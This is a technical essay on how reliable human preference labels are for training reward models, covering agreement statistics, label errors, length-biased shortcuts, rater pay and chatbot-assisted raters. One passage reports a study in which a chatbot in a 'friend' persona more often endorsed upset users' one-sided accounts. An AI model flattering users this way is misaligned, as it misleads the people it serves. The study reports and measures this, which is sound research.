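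The calculation assumes that new pairs are free and just as informative as the old ones. If a specialist has to write each prompt, a new prompt may cost more than a label, which favours extra labels on existing pairs. Extra labels are also more useful in a test set, where label errors make a good model look worse than it is. A sensible compromise is to collect one label for each training pair and several for each test pair, in addition to the overlap sample.

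### What label errors do to training

More labels per pair would not fix every error in a reward model, because some errors remain even when the labels are perfectly reliable. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) show this with a small simulation in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*. They had found that human raters matched domain experts only about 70% of the time, and groups of AI raters about 64%, so they simulated a perfect rater to see what would happen without such errors. The simulation had eight prompts and eight possible responses, with one correct response for each prompt. For every prompt, the rater compared the correct response with two others chosen at random. The reward model was still far from correct, and so was the model trained against it.

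Yan and colleagues blame thin coverage of the possible responses and disturbances in training. Five of the seven wrong responses to each prompt were never compared with the correct one, so nothing in the labels prevented the reward model from scoring them too highly. They then trained three more reward models from different random starting points, and trained the language model to do well on both the original reward model and whichever of the new ones gave it the lowest reward. This time the language model learned the correct responses. The example is small, but real training data also cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses. Alpha measures agreement only on the responses that were compared, so even an alpha of 1 gives no information about the rest.

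When labels do contain errors, the damage depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Random errors mainly shrink the reward gaps between responses. Suppose one response is plainly better but one rater in six picks the other. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives a reward gap of about 1.6. With an alpha of 0.8, the gap would be about 2.9. In both cases, the better response gets the higher reward. Reinforcement learning also penalizes the model for moving too far from its original version, so a team can partly offset the smaller gaps by reducing that penalty.

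Reidsma and Carletta compared random and patterned errors in a simulation. They generated 3,000 items, each with a feature and a true label that could take five values. They then made 200 corrupted versions of the labels to imitate human coders, with kappas from 0 to 1. For each version, they trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones. They also varied how strongly the features were related to the labels.

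When the errors were random, the network did not learn them, even at very low kappas, because the errors had no pattern. Its test score understated its accuracy because the test counted some of its correct answers as mistakes.

The same correction can be made for preference labels. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of the groups they had trained on, and raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which implies a label accuracy of about 84%. If errors are random and equally likely on every pair, then:

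true accuracy of the model = (measured accuracy − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

The result is about 83%, so the reward models would have been about as accurate as a single rater. This figure is too high if the models also learned the raters' habits, because a mistake that a model copies from a rater is counted as correct.

Reidsma and Carletta showed this effect by making their simulated coders overuse the rarest of the five labels. The network learned this overuse, which was also present in the test labels, so it seemed more accurate than it was. When features and labels were very strongly related, this happened only at kappas below about 0.55. When the relationship was moderate or strong, it happened at kappas that researchers consider tolerable, and when the relationship was weak, it happened even at kappas above 0.8. Replacing kappa with alpha or changing the amount of data made little difference.

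The simulation used one feature and five categories, but preference labels can show the same problem. Suppose length is unrelated to quality, so the longer response is better in half the pairs. One group of raters makes random errors. The other errs only when the shorter response is better, choosing the longer one in 21% of those pairs.

| | Random errors | Errors that favour length |
|---|---|---|
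| Alpha | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Label accuracy | 91% | 89% |
| Longer response wins | 50% | 61% |

The two sets of labels have the same alpha, and accuracy differs by less than 2 points, but a reward model trained on the second set learns to prefer longer responses. Collecting more labels from these raters would not correct this bias, because the model would only learn the same preference for length more precisely.

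A team can find such a pattern by examining the disagreements. Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether one coder's labels are related to the other's. This doesn't work for binary choices, because when two raters disagree, one's choice determines the other's. With three labels per pair, a team can examine the lone dissenters instead. In the example, dissenters chose the longer response in 79% of the 2–1 splits, compared with 50% when errors are random. The same check works for any feature the team can record, such as lists, flattery or position on the screen. For complicated patterns, Reidsma and Carletta recommend running a simulation like theirs with the kind and amount of disagreement the team suspects.

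### Does filtering improve the reward model?

The two teams that wrote most about filtering seem to reach opposite conclusions. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering generally made the reward model less accurate, and that leaving out raters with poor agreement did not help, though they had already dismissed the weakest raters. Wang and colleagues considered agreement crucial for training on HelpSteer2, arguing that noisy scores could make it harder for a model to learn what deserves a high score.

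Their evidence includes a comparison of reward models built on the same language model, Llama 3 70B, but trained on different datasets. The main test was RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score one response above another. The last column gives results that Wang and colleagues reported separately, on older test sets.

| Training data | RewardBench | Older test sets |
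|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 66.5% |
| Open Assistant | 79.1% | 66.7% |
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | 73.9% | 68.8% |
| HelpSteer | 66.1% | 67.7% |

HelpSteer2 has a large lead on RewardBench, especially for a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, but no advantage on the older test sets. Its predecessor, HelpSteer, had one rater per response, but HelpSteer2 also had different prompts, responses from stronger models, and raters who scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other. Any of these differences could explain part of the gain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

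Most comparisons in the summarisation project had only one label, so removing a label meant losing the comparison. HelpSteer2 had several scores per sample, so until its last filter the team could discard outlying scores and keep the sample. HelpSteer2's reward models also learned to predict averaged scores, which a single extreme score can shift considerably.

In the example of answers that cite a source, removing the labels of a small group of less accurate raters makes the advantage of citing a source more visible but leaves fewer pairs. These two effects cancel when the group's accuracy exceeds 50% by half as much as the other raters' does. If the others are right 84% of the time, the break-even accuracy is 67%. Raters at that level would agree with their colleagues on about 61% of pairs, compared with 72.5% among the others. Removing the group's labels is likely to help only if its accuracy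 is below the break-even level.

This fits the finding that dropping low-agreement raters did not help. In the summarisation project, even the least proficient contractors agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons. However, the calculation assumes random errors, and a rater whose errors follow a pattern can do more harm than you would expect from their agreement rate.

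Stiennon and colleagues filtered the labels they used to choose between reward models. Contractors recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale. For each contractor, the team set a threshold above which labels should match the researchers' choices 80% of the time on average, and put only labels above it in the validation set. Clearer labels make it easier to tell which of two reward models is better, and leaving labels out of the validation set doesn't reduce the training data. But confident labels probably come from easier comparisons, in which case accuracy on this set overstates how well a model would do on all comparisons.

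To test a filter, a team should train three reward models: one on all the labels, one on the filtered labels, and one on a random selection of the same size as the filtered set. Comparing the filtered and random models shows whether the filter removes the right labels, and comparing the filtered and full models shows whether removing them is worth the loss of data. The test pairs should be unfiltered, because filtered pairs would unfairly favor the model trained on filtered labels.

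## Raters who are paid and hurried

Alpha and the ICC assume that raters work independently and with similar care. Pay and time limits make both assumptions less likely to hold, because a careless label usually earns as much as a careful one. Raters who save time by guessing lower the coefficient, but it rises if enough of them use the same shortcut.

### Guesses and shared shortcuts

Suppose each label has a probability s of being a coin toss, whatever the pair and whatever other raters do, and is otherwise the label a careful rater would give. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe careless preference raters in this way. Two labels on the same pair are both careful with probability (1 − s)², in which case they agree at the careful rate a. If either is a coin toss, they agree half the time:

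new agreement = (1 − s)² × a + (1 − (1 − s)²) × 1/2

When a coin toss also decides which response is called A, alpha is twice the agreement minus one, so:

new alpha = (1 − s)² × old alpha

With 20% random labels, an alpha of 0.46 becomes 0.64 × 0.46 = 0.29.

Now suppose that hurried raters don't guess but pick the longer response, and that length is unrelated to quality. Let h be the share of labels that follow this cue, again independently for each label. Two labels that both follow it always agree. If only one does, they agree half the time, because the cue is unrelated to what a careful rater would choose:

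new agreement = h² + 2h(1 − h) × 1/2 + (1 − h)² × a

new alpha = h² + (1 − h)² × old alpha

If alpha starts at 0.26, about the level of Anthropic's early data, and 60% of the labels come to depend only on response length, alpha rises to 0.36 + 0.16 × 0.26 = 0.40. Label accuracy falls from about 76% to 60%, because the labels based on length are right only half the time.

Guessing and following length do the same damage to accuracy, but alpha can't show this:

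| Share of labels affected | Label accuracy | Alpha if they are random | Alpha if they follow length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 70% | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 40% | 65% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 55% | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 1 |

A shortcut that only a few raters use lowers alpha, because they disagree with everyone else. Alpha rises above its old value only when the share of labels that follow the shortcut exceeds 2 × old alpha / (1 + old alpha), which is 41% for an alpha of 0.26 and 63% for 0.46. The effects of random labeling and a shortcut on alpha can also cancel out. If 10% of labels are random and 65% are based on length, an alpha of 0.46 becomes 0.45, while accuracy drops from 84% to 58%.

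In a large pool with random assignment, these results are the same whether every rater is occasionally careless or some raters always are. They change if carelessness is concentrated on particular pairs, such as the longest ones. If all raters guess on the same 20% of pairs, alpha falls only to 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.37. If they all follow length on the same 60% of pairs, alpha rises from 0.26 to 0.70. Following a cue that is related to quality lowers accuracy by less than the table shows.

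### What each pay scheme rewards

A rater paid by the hour gains nothing by rushing, unless the employer sets a time target. But hourly pay doesn't reward care either, so the rater's incentive depends on how the employer decides whom to keep.

Paying raters per task rewards speed. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP, quotes a data labeller in Colombia who earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. At 25 cents, a rater who spends three minutes on each task makes $5 an hour, and one who spends 30 seconds makes $30. The payment doesn't offset this incentive to rush, so employers who pay per task usually need some check on quality.

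One way to detect careless raters is to have an expert relabel some of each rater's pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many pairs it would take to tell a fully careful rater from one who guesses on a tenth or a fifth of the labels. For three of the four preference datasets they examined, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 pairs per rater, because many pairs are close calls on which careful people differ. A company with enough expert time for this could have the experts do the labelling instead.

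One proposal is to give raters some pairs twice and pay them according to how often they agree with themselves, which needs no expert and doesn't penalise unusual tastes. Its weakness is that it assumes careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer response would have perfect self-agreement and earn the full bonus.

Known-answer items avoid this problem if their answers are sound. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that such items should have clear answers and look like ordinary pairs. To find candidates, they take the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model matched the human label on more than 90% of the pairs in its most certain tenth. They suggest that experts then review the selection. The review matters because a reward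 model may itself favour long or flattering answers.

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested two kinds of check question with 90 raters on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies. Some checks were real pairs with clear answers, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each kind, they compared the raters who got every check right with those who missed at least one. The difference in accuracy on the remaining pairs was larger when the checks were real pairs. A rater can spot an instruction while skimming, so passing that kind of check is weak evidence of having read anything else. The comparison shows which checks better identify careful raters, but not whether a bonus makes raters more careful.

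Employers often pay a bonus only to raters who pass a threshold. A rater who is almost sure to pass can then take less care and still expect to pass narrowly. In theory, pay that rises steadily with the score works better. *How Humans Help LLMs* measures the employer's loss compared with being able to observe care directly. With n checks per rater, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a pass-or-fail bonus and 1/n under proportional pay. Going from 25 checks to 100 would therefore cut the loss to about 42% of its original size with the pass-or-fail bonus and to 25% with proportional pay. These rates come from a mathematical model and describe large numbers of checks, so they may be a poor guide when checks are few.

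Paying or dismissing raters according to how often they match their colleagues is the riskiest scheme for interpreting alpha, because it rewards guessing what others will choose. Suppose a careful rater sees that the shorter response is better. If 60% of colleagues' labels simply favor the longer response and the rest are right 76% of the time, a colleague will pick the longer response about 70% of the time, so the careful rater will lose the bonus on most such pairs by answering honestly. Under these assumptions, a dishonest answer becomes more likely to earn the bonus once about 34% of labels favor the longer response, and each rater who switches strengthens the incentive for the others. HelpSteer2's vendor removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others, which creates a similar incentive if the raters know about it.

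Economists have designed subtler payments based on other people's answers. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) proposes one for pairwise comparisons that combines a bonus for matching one colleague with a penalty for matching another. It assumes that if a rater prefers response X to response Y, other raters will choose X over a third response, Z, more often than they choose Y over Z. If the colleagues are chosen suitably, each rater earns the most on average by answering honestly, as long as the others are honest too, and clicking the same button every time earns nothing on average. But raters who all picked the longer response would also fit this pattern, because lengths are ordered in the same consistent way, so the payment can't by itself distinguish a shared shortcut from a shared judgement of quality.

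### Working conditions in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent figures on American raters come from AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers with 15 in-depth interviews. AWU-CWA is a union for workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. Both campaign for better conditions, and the workers who answered may be unhappier than average. The survey also covers other data work, such as rating search results, so its percentages don't describe preference raters alone.

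More than half of the workers who were given an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. About 87% said they were regularly given tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, but only 30% of respondents were paid for time without tasks. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median number of paid hours was 29 a week. Workers also complained about unpaid training and unclear evaluation metrics.

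Each of these conditions could affect the coefficient. Short time limits encourage guesses and shortcuts. Poorly trained raters may invent their own standards, which lowers alpha, or rely on obvious features such as length, which can raise it. Raters who wait unpaid for tasks have a reason to hurry through them. The survey did not measure label quality, so these effects are plausible but unproven.

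Changing guidelines can lower agreement even among careful raters, because two people may label the same pair under different rules. In September 2025 the Guardian reported on the people who rate answers from Google's AI. It interviewed 10 current and former employees of one contractor, according to an extract on sociologist Antonio Casilli's website (*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025). In another extract, in Slashdot's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, an anonymous rater complains that guidelines changed too fast to apply consistently. Ten interviews can't establish how common this problem is, but a project can check for it by recording which version of the guidelines applied to each label and computing alpha within each version.

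Experts earn far more. Dawn cites rates of $30 to $50 an hour at Scale AI's Outlier, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions rates of $150 or more for some professionals. Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

Good pay doesn't remove the pressure on raters whose work can end suddenly. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a writer who took gig work with Mercor and had to agree to monitoring software on her computer. Her first project stopped after two days, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer, to judge chatbot conversations for tone and instruction-following, came on a Sunday evening with 45 minutes' notice. Fearing that this job would end too, she worked until she had to sleep.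 She is one person speaking under a pseudonym, but her reason for working while exhausted would apply to anyone whose project might end without warning.

Scale AI disputes part of this account. It told AFP that its pay bands are clear and that its hourly rates equal or exceed the local minimum wage. The company's main critic in AFP's report is vice-president of a Kenyan association of data labellers, so both sides have an interest in how readers see the work.

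Low pay and vetting by country have also created a trade in accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including advertisements that show a screenshot of an Outlier dashboard. The person labeling may therefore not be the one who passed the screening test. If one person controls two accounts and both receive the same pair, the project will count that person's agreement with themselves as agreement between independent raters.

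### Raters who ask a chatbot

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best estimate of how often people use a chatbot to do online tasks. The researchers obtained the chat histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and matched them with 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.0% of the submissions (95% interval 0.7% to 1.3%), with no detectable rise over time.

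Most of these workers (68%) had used AI at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and 55% involved subjective material such as preferences. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, and paid for all 60 reviewed cases in which the instructions had clearly prohibited AI.

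The 1% could be too low, because three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services more than once a month and the study didn't include those histories. It could be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the sample included only regular ChatGPT users. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% admitted using AI on a study. An indirect method that hid individual answers gave 14%, which was not significantly different.

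Other platforms can be much worse. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in the summer of 2025. From keystrokes, pasted text and the answers themselves, Xu and Malkin suspected chatbot use by fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a long-established marketplace for small online tasks. They could not verify these suspicions, and they looked for chatbot use in written answers, where it is more tempting than in tasks done by clicking.

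Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers said they had seen chatbot-written ones. This figure does not measure how many of the answers were written by chatbots.

None of these figures covers the contractors who produce preference data for the large AI companies, and nobody has published a rate for them. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors lost their jobs for using AI tools, and that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors audit their staff for AI use.

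Agreement statistics may not reveal chatbot use because a chatbot's labels can agree with careful people's labels about as well as those people agree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) found this for political texts. The three researchers took tasks from 14 published studies, labelled 100 texts for each, and collected labels from 13 language models and 165 crowd workers. Recent models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, while crowd workers agreed with the researchers much less often. The models and the researchers also tended to disagree about the same texts. The tasks applied written rules to yes-or-no questions, which people agree on more easily than matters of taste, so the result may not fully apply to preference labels.

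*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) replaced one human rater at a time with a language model, recomputed alpha and tested whether the change stayed within a small margin. It did for a set of film ratings. For judgements of political statements, the test could not establish that the model was equivalent to the human raters, though this does not prove that they differed.

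The earlier derivation can be extended to chatbots. If a share c of labels comes from a chatbot, then:

new alpha = (1 − c)² × alpha between people + 2c(1 − c) × alpha between people and chatbot + c² × alpha between chatbot labels

Suppose that alpha is 0.8 between two raters who consult the same chatbot, and 0.46 between any two raters when at least one of them works without it. If 30% of the labels come from the chatbot, overall alpha rises only from 0.46 to 0.49. Even with a large sample, a team could hardly distinguish this increase from ordinary variation between projects. If 80% do, alpha rises to 0.68, and the team would probably credit its raters with better work.

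A chatbot can make raters agree more often even if they don't copy it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 Prolific workers, in groups of five, tagged quotations from community conversations with themes. When workers couldn't see GPT-4's suggested tags, 40% of those tags got votes from at least three of the five people, and 8% got votes from all five. In the conditions that showed the suggestions, 81–87% got at least three votes. When the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance, 38% got all five votes.

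The workers with suggestions took no less time than the others and failed simple comprehension checks no more often, so they were not obviously careless. But their labels were no longer independent, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that giving several raters the same suggestions raises reliability statistics. A labelling tool that shows raters a model's provisional verdict or summary is therefore likely to raise alpha, whether or not the labels improve.

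### Checks that agreement cannot replace

The next table shows how five kinds of rater would perform on three checks, none of which compares raters with each other. Its entries hold if the software shuffles the responses, length is unrelated to quality, and the shorter response is correct in half of the known-answer items.

| Rater | Picks the same response when a pair returns in swapped order | Known-answer items correct | Picks the longer response |
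|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks on the left | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer response | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Copies a chatbot | High | High | Depends on the chatbot |
| Reads carefully but has unusual tastes | High | High | Depends on the rater |

The team can catch the first three raters with known-answer items, but only if it balances the items. If the longer response is correct in 90% of them, a rater who looks only at length will score 90%. Some items should also have the decisive flaw near the end of a response, because raters often stop reading early. De Langis and colleagues, who tracked which words their raters uncovered with the mouse, found that skipped words clustered near the ends of responses, especially rejected ones. If most raters miss the same errors because they stop early, their agreement won't drop.

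The team should calculate how often each rater picks the longer response and compare that rate with those of colleagues who received a similar mix of pairs. With 100 pairs per rater, the margin of error is about 10 points, so small differences could be due to chance. This comparison won't reveal a shortcut that everyone uses. In the example where 60% of labels follow length, every rater might pick the longer response about 80% of the time. To detect a shared shortcut, the team needs an outside reference, such as a few hundred pairs labelled by people with ample time and no bonus for matching anyone.

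Time per item is useful mainly for catching extreme cases. In de Langis and colleagues' study, the two responses in a pair had about 270 words in total, and raters spent around 320 milliseconds per word, or nearly a minute and a half per pair. They had to uncover the text with a mouse, which slows reading, but a rater who decides after five seconds still can't have read both responses in full.

Slower reading is not a sign of better labels. Raters who disagreed with each other read slightly more slowly than those who agreed (338 against 315 milliseconds per word), probably because harder pairs take longer. Both groups uncovered almost the same share of the words. Raters could also meet a strict minimum time by waiting, and the rule would penalize those who rightly reject an obviously bad response after one sentence.

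Completion time is an even weaker indicator of chatbot use. Sehgal and colleagues found that assisted submissions tended to take longer, perhaps because people are more likely to seek help with long tasks. Yet 28 of the 44 researchers who had seen chatbot-written answers named unusually fast completion as a sign.

As the table shows, a rater who copies a good chatbot can look just like a careful one. Xu and Malkin note that language models pass ordinary attention checks, perhaps more reliably than people do. Telling the two kinds of rater apart takes evidence of how they worked, such as copied text or frequent switching to another window. These signs are fallible too. A rater may switch windows for a legitimate reason, as HelpSteer3's raters were allowed to look up facts, and one who photographs the screen with a phone may leave neither sign. Blocking copy and paste reduced suspected chatbot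 use on Mechanical Turk, but Xu and Malkin found that data quality got worse.

### What spam filters remove

Many projects try to filter out careless raters by removing people whose answers are unusual. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how well this works. They needed datasets that kept the spammers' answers and identified the spammers by other means, such as failed quality checks. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered qualified. In one, 123 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and 19 of the people were spammers. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their work, and 40 were spammers.

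They tried three filters. One ranks raters by their average Cohen's kappa with everyone else. CrowdTruth also scores agreement but allows for ambiguous items, and MACE estimates the probability that each rater is answering properly rather than spamming. On the safety data, kappa and MACE classified raters slightly better than a rule that removes nobody, but only when they removed a small share of raters, and they did best at 2–4%. On the Mechanical Turk data, no filter ever did better than removing nobody.

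When the filters removed more than about 5% of people, the average answers in the remaining data moved further from those of the genuine raters, and the answers generally became less varied. The filters were removing people who disagreed, many of whom were not spammers.

The methods for detecting spammers failed partly because they relied on spammers being erratic. Most of the real spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat a single answer. On a question such as whether a conversation is harmful, someone who always answers "no" agrees with the majority most of the time and gets a respectable score, higher than that of a thoughtful person with a minority view.

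If the software shuffles the responses, a rater who always clicks on the left is in effect choosing at random, and an agreement filter can detect this. Raters who always pick the longer response are harder to detect because they agree with one another. Suppose 60% of raters do this and the other 40% are careful, with an alpha of 0.26 among themselves. Each rater who follows length agrees with a randomly chosen colleague on 80% of pairs, and each careful rater on only 55%. A filter that removes the raters with the lowest agreement would start with the careful ones. If it removed all of them, alpha would rise from 0.40 to 1, and the labels would contain no information about quality.

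Teams should therefore remove raters or withhold their pay only on evidence that doesn't depend on matching colleagues, such as repeated failures on balanced known-answer items. A low agreement score is a reason to review a rater's work. If a team does filter by agreement, Fleisig and colleagues' results suggest removing fewer than 5% of raters.

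## Raters who differ in expertise or in values

Alpha and the agreement form of the ICC treat raters as interchangeable. This assumption fails when some raters know more than others or when raters want different things from an answer. Alpha can be the same in both cases, even though better-informed labels can correct a novice's error but can't resolve a difference in values, where nobody is mistaken.

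### A knowledgeable minority

Suppose one response in a pair is fluent but wrong, and the other is clumsy but right. A novice picks the fluent one 80% of the time and an expert 5%. Two novices agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of such pairs, while a novice and an expert agree on 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 23%. A filter based on agreement therefore removes the expert. Voting makes the labels worse, because the majority of three novices picks the wrong response 90% of the time.

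The novices' alpha on these pairs is 0.36. The formula that converts alpha into label accuracy holds only when raters are right more often than wrong. It gives 80% here, but the novices' true accuracy is 20%.

In most datasets, only some pairs are misleading. Suppose that on ordinary pairs novices are right 84% of the time and the expert is right 95% of the time. On those pairs, the expert agrees with a novice 81% of the time, while two novices agree 73% of the time. The expert's overall agreement falls below the novices' only when misleading pairs make up more than about 14% of the data. Below that share, a filter based on agreement would keep the expert, but the novices would still outvote the expert on the misleading pairs.

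### Comparisons of experts with other raters

Yan and colleagues compared the judgments of experts and members of the general public on 209 pairs of responses, on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics. The experts were highly educated employees with several rounds of training. Each group judged whether the first response in a pair was better than, equal to or worse than the second. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the rest, one group judged the responses equal and the other preferred one.

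Leaving out ties raised the agreement to 77%, with opposite verdicts in 6.5% of cases. One group must still have seen a tie in the remaining 16.5%, so when both groups picked a side, they agreed about 92% of the time (77 / 83.5). The public seldom preferred a response that the experts had rejected, and most of the disagreement was about whether one response was better than the other.

The 64% agreement between AI raters and experts comes from 85 pairs that the team selected mainly because the two human groups had disagreed, so it is not comparable with the 70%. On these pairs, the AI raters agreed with the public only 44% of the time.

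Yan and colleagues don't report how often two experts agreed on the same pair, so we can't tell whether the public agreed with the experts any less than the experts agreed with each other. *BigCodeArena* (2025) makes this comparison for code. Two programmers with more than five years of experience ran the code from 470 conversations on a public comparison platform and chose the better response. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, an average of 83.2%, which is also how often they agreed with each other. The public may have matched the experts this closely because running a program exposes many faults that only an expert would find by reading the code.

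Training matters more when raters have to apply written rules. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had people classify tweets and news articles by topic, stance and similar criteria. Trained students agreed with each other 79% of the time, while workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk agreed 56% of the time.

The gap between experts and laypeople is wider on health questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written as patients might ask them. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the three models, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably. For ChatGPT, answers that physicians found more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand. The groups were small, and part of the contrast may arise because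 they didn't rate all the same qualities.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether laypeople notice when a chatbot endorses an upset person's view. GPT-5.6 answered 2,991 Reddit posts by people venting or seeking advice, once by default, once as a friend and once as a therapist. The friend version more often endorsed the writer's account of events or moral judgement of other people, and the therapist version more often offered another view. Lay raters found the versions similarly helpful. By majority vote, they detected only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had identified, but correctly recognised 86% of the responses that contained none. Missing an endorsement is a mistake, but whether a chatbot should endorse an upset person's view is a separate question. The study did not measure how the responses affected users.

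Experts can also agree because they use the same shortcut. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience to compare answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had been told to write excellent, good or intermediate answers. The lawyers preferred the answer from the higher quality level 66.9% of the time and agreed with the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. The second figure measures agreement about the levels, because the lawyers usually saw different versions of the answers.

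The better answers also tended to be longer. In 300 further comparisons, the team rewrote the weaker answer to reverse the difference in length. The results suggest that length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance, or 11 of the 17 points. Yang and colleagues caution that this needn't be a bias, since careful legal work often takes more words. But expert labels still need to be checked for shared shortcuts, just as other labels do.

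### Experts who disagree about what is good

Experts don't agree closely with each other on some questions, so skill can't be the only source of disagreement between raters. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, had 73 programmers compare 2,944 pairs of Python solutions. The solutions in each pair differed in the amount of commenting, division into functions, readability or computational complexity, and every programmer had first passed a test in recognising such differences. Three programmers rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

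Two programmers' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, and by 1.93 for commenting. If they had picked numbers at random, with all six equally likely, the average difference would have been 1.94, though the comparison with chance depends on how often they used each number. The programmers could all see which solution had more comments, but they hardly agreed on whether that was good. Disagreement about complexity is less a matter of taste than disagreement about the other three criteria, because one programmer may think of the worst case and another of typical inputs.

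Differences of principle are more serious. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health on eight qualities, each from 1 to 5. ICC(2,1) ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed more on responses about suicidal thoughts, with an average deviation of 0.60 points, than on those about attention deficit disorder (0.46).

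In interviews, one psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another asked whether the response would lead someone to seek help, and the third stressed cultural context. The ICC was lowest for how clearly a response conveyed the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 for this because few reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy.

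Alpha for this quality was −0.20. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as structured disagreement, in which some raters score low when another scores high. But different standards alone can make alpha negative. If one rater gave every response a 4, another a 3 and a third a 2, alpha would be −0.5, even though no rater ranked any response above another. The ICC for the same quality was slightly positive (0.09), which fits different standards better than opposite rankings. If each psychiatrist compared two responses instead, a constant difference in standards would cancel out, but a psychiatrist who gives almost every response a 2 would have few preferences to report.

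Judgements of creative writing involve both skill and taste. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in writing strongly preferred passages by human authors to passages from prompted AI models. The 516 general readers chose the AI's passage for quality in 50–62% of comparisons, depending on the model. Kappa for quality was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers. The low figure could mean that general readers have firm but different tastes, or that they choose almost at random. Only repeated labels from the same readers could distinguish the two.

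The gap between experts and lay readers also depends on what they compare. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a majority of experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted models, and a majority of lay readers did so in 44.0%. After the models were fine-tuned on particular authors' books, these figures fell to 37.8% and 31.1%. The experts may have been reacting to clichés and ornate phrasing that fine-tuning removed. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds that one type of reader, mostly laypeople, gives more weight to accessible text and rich language. Valuing accessibility is not a mistake that a literary expert should correct.

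### Two groups with opposite views

Suppose a pool has two equally large groups of raters, who share a view on 70% of response pairs and hold opposite views on the other 30%. Each rater follows the group's view 90% of the time. Two raters from the same group then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of response pairs. Raters from different groups also agree on 82% of the shared-view pairs, but on only 18% of the opposed ones, so they agree on 0.7 × 82% + 0.3 × 18% = 62.8% overall. If the two responses in each pair are labeled A and B at random, chance agreement is 50%, and alpha is 0.64 within groups and 0.26 between them. In a large pool, about half of all pairs of raters come from the same group, so pooled alpha is about 0.45.

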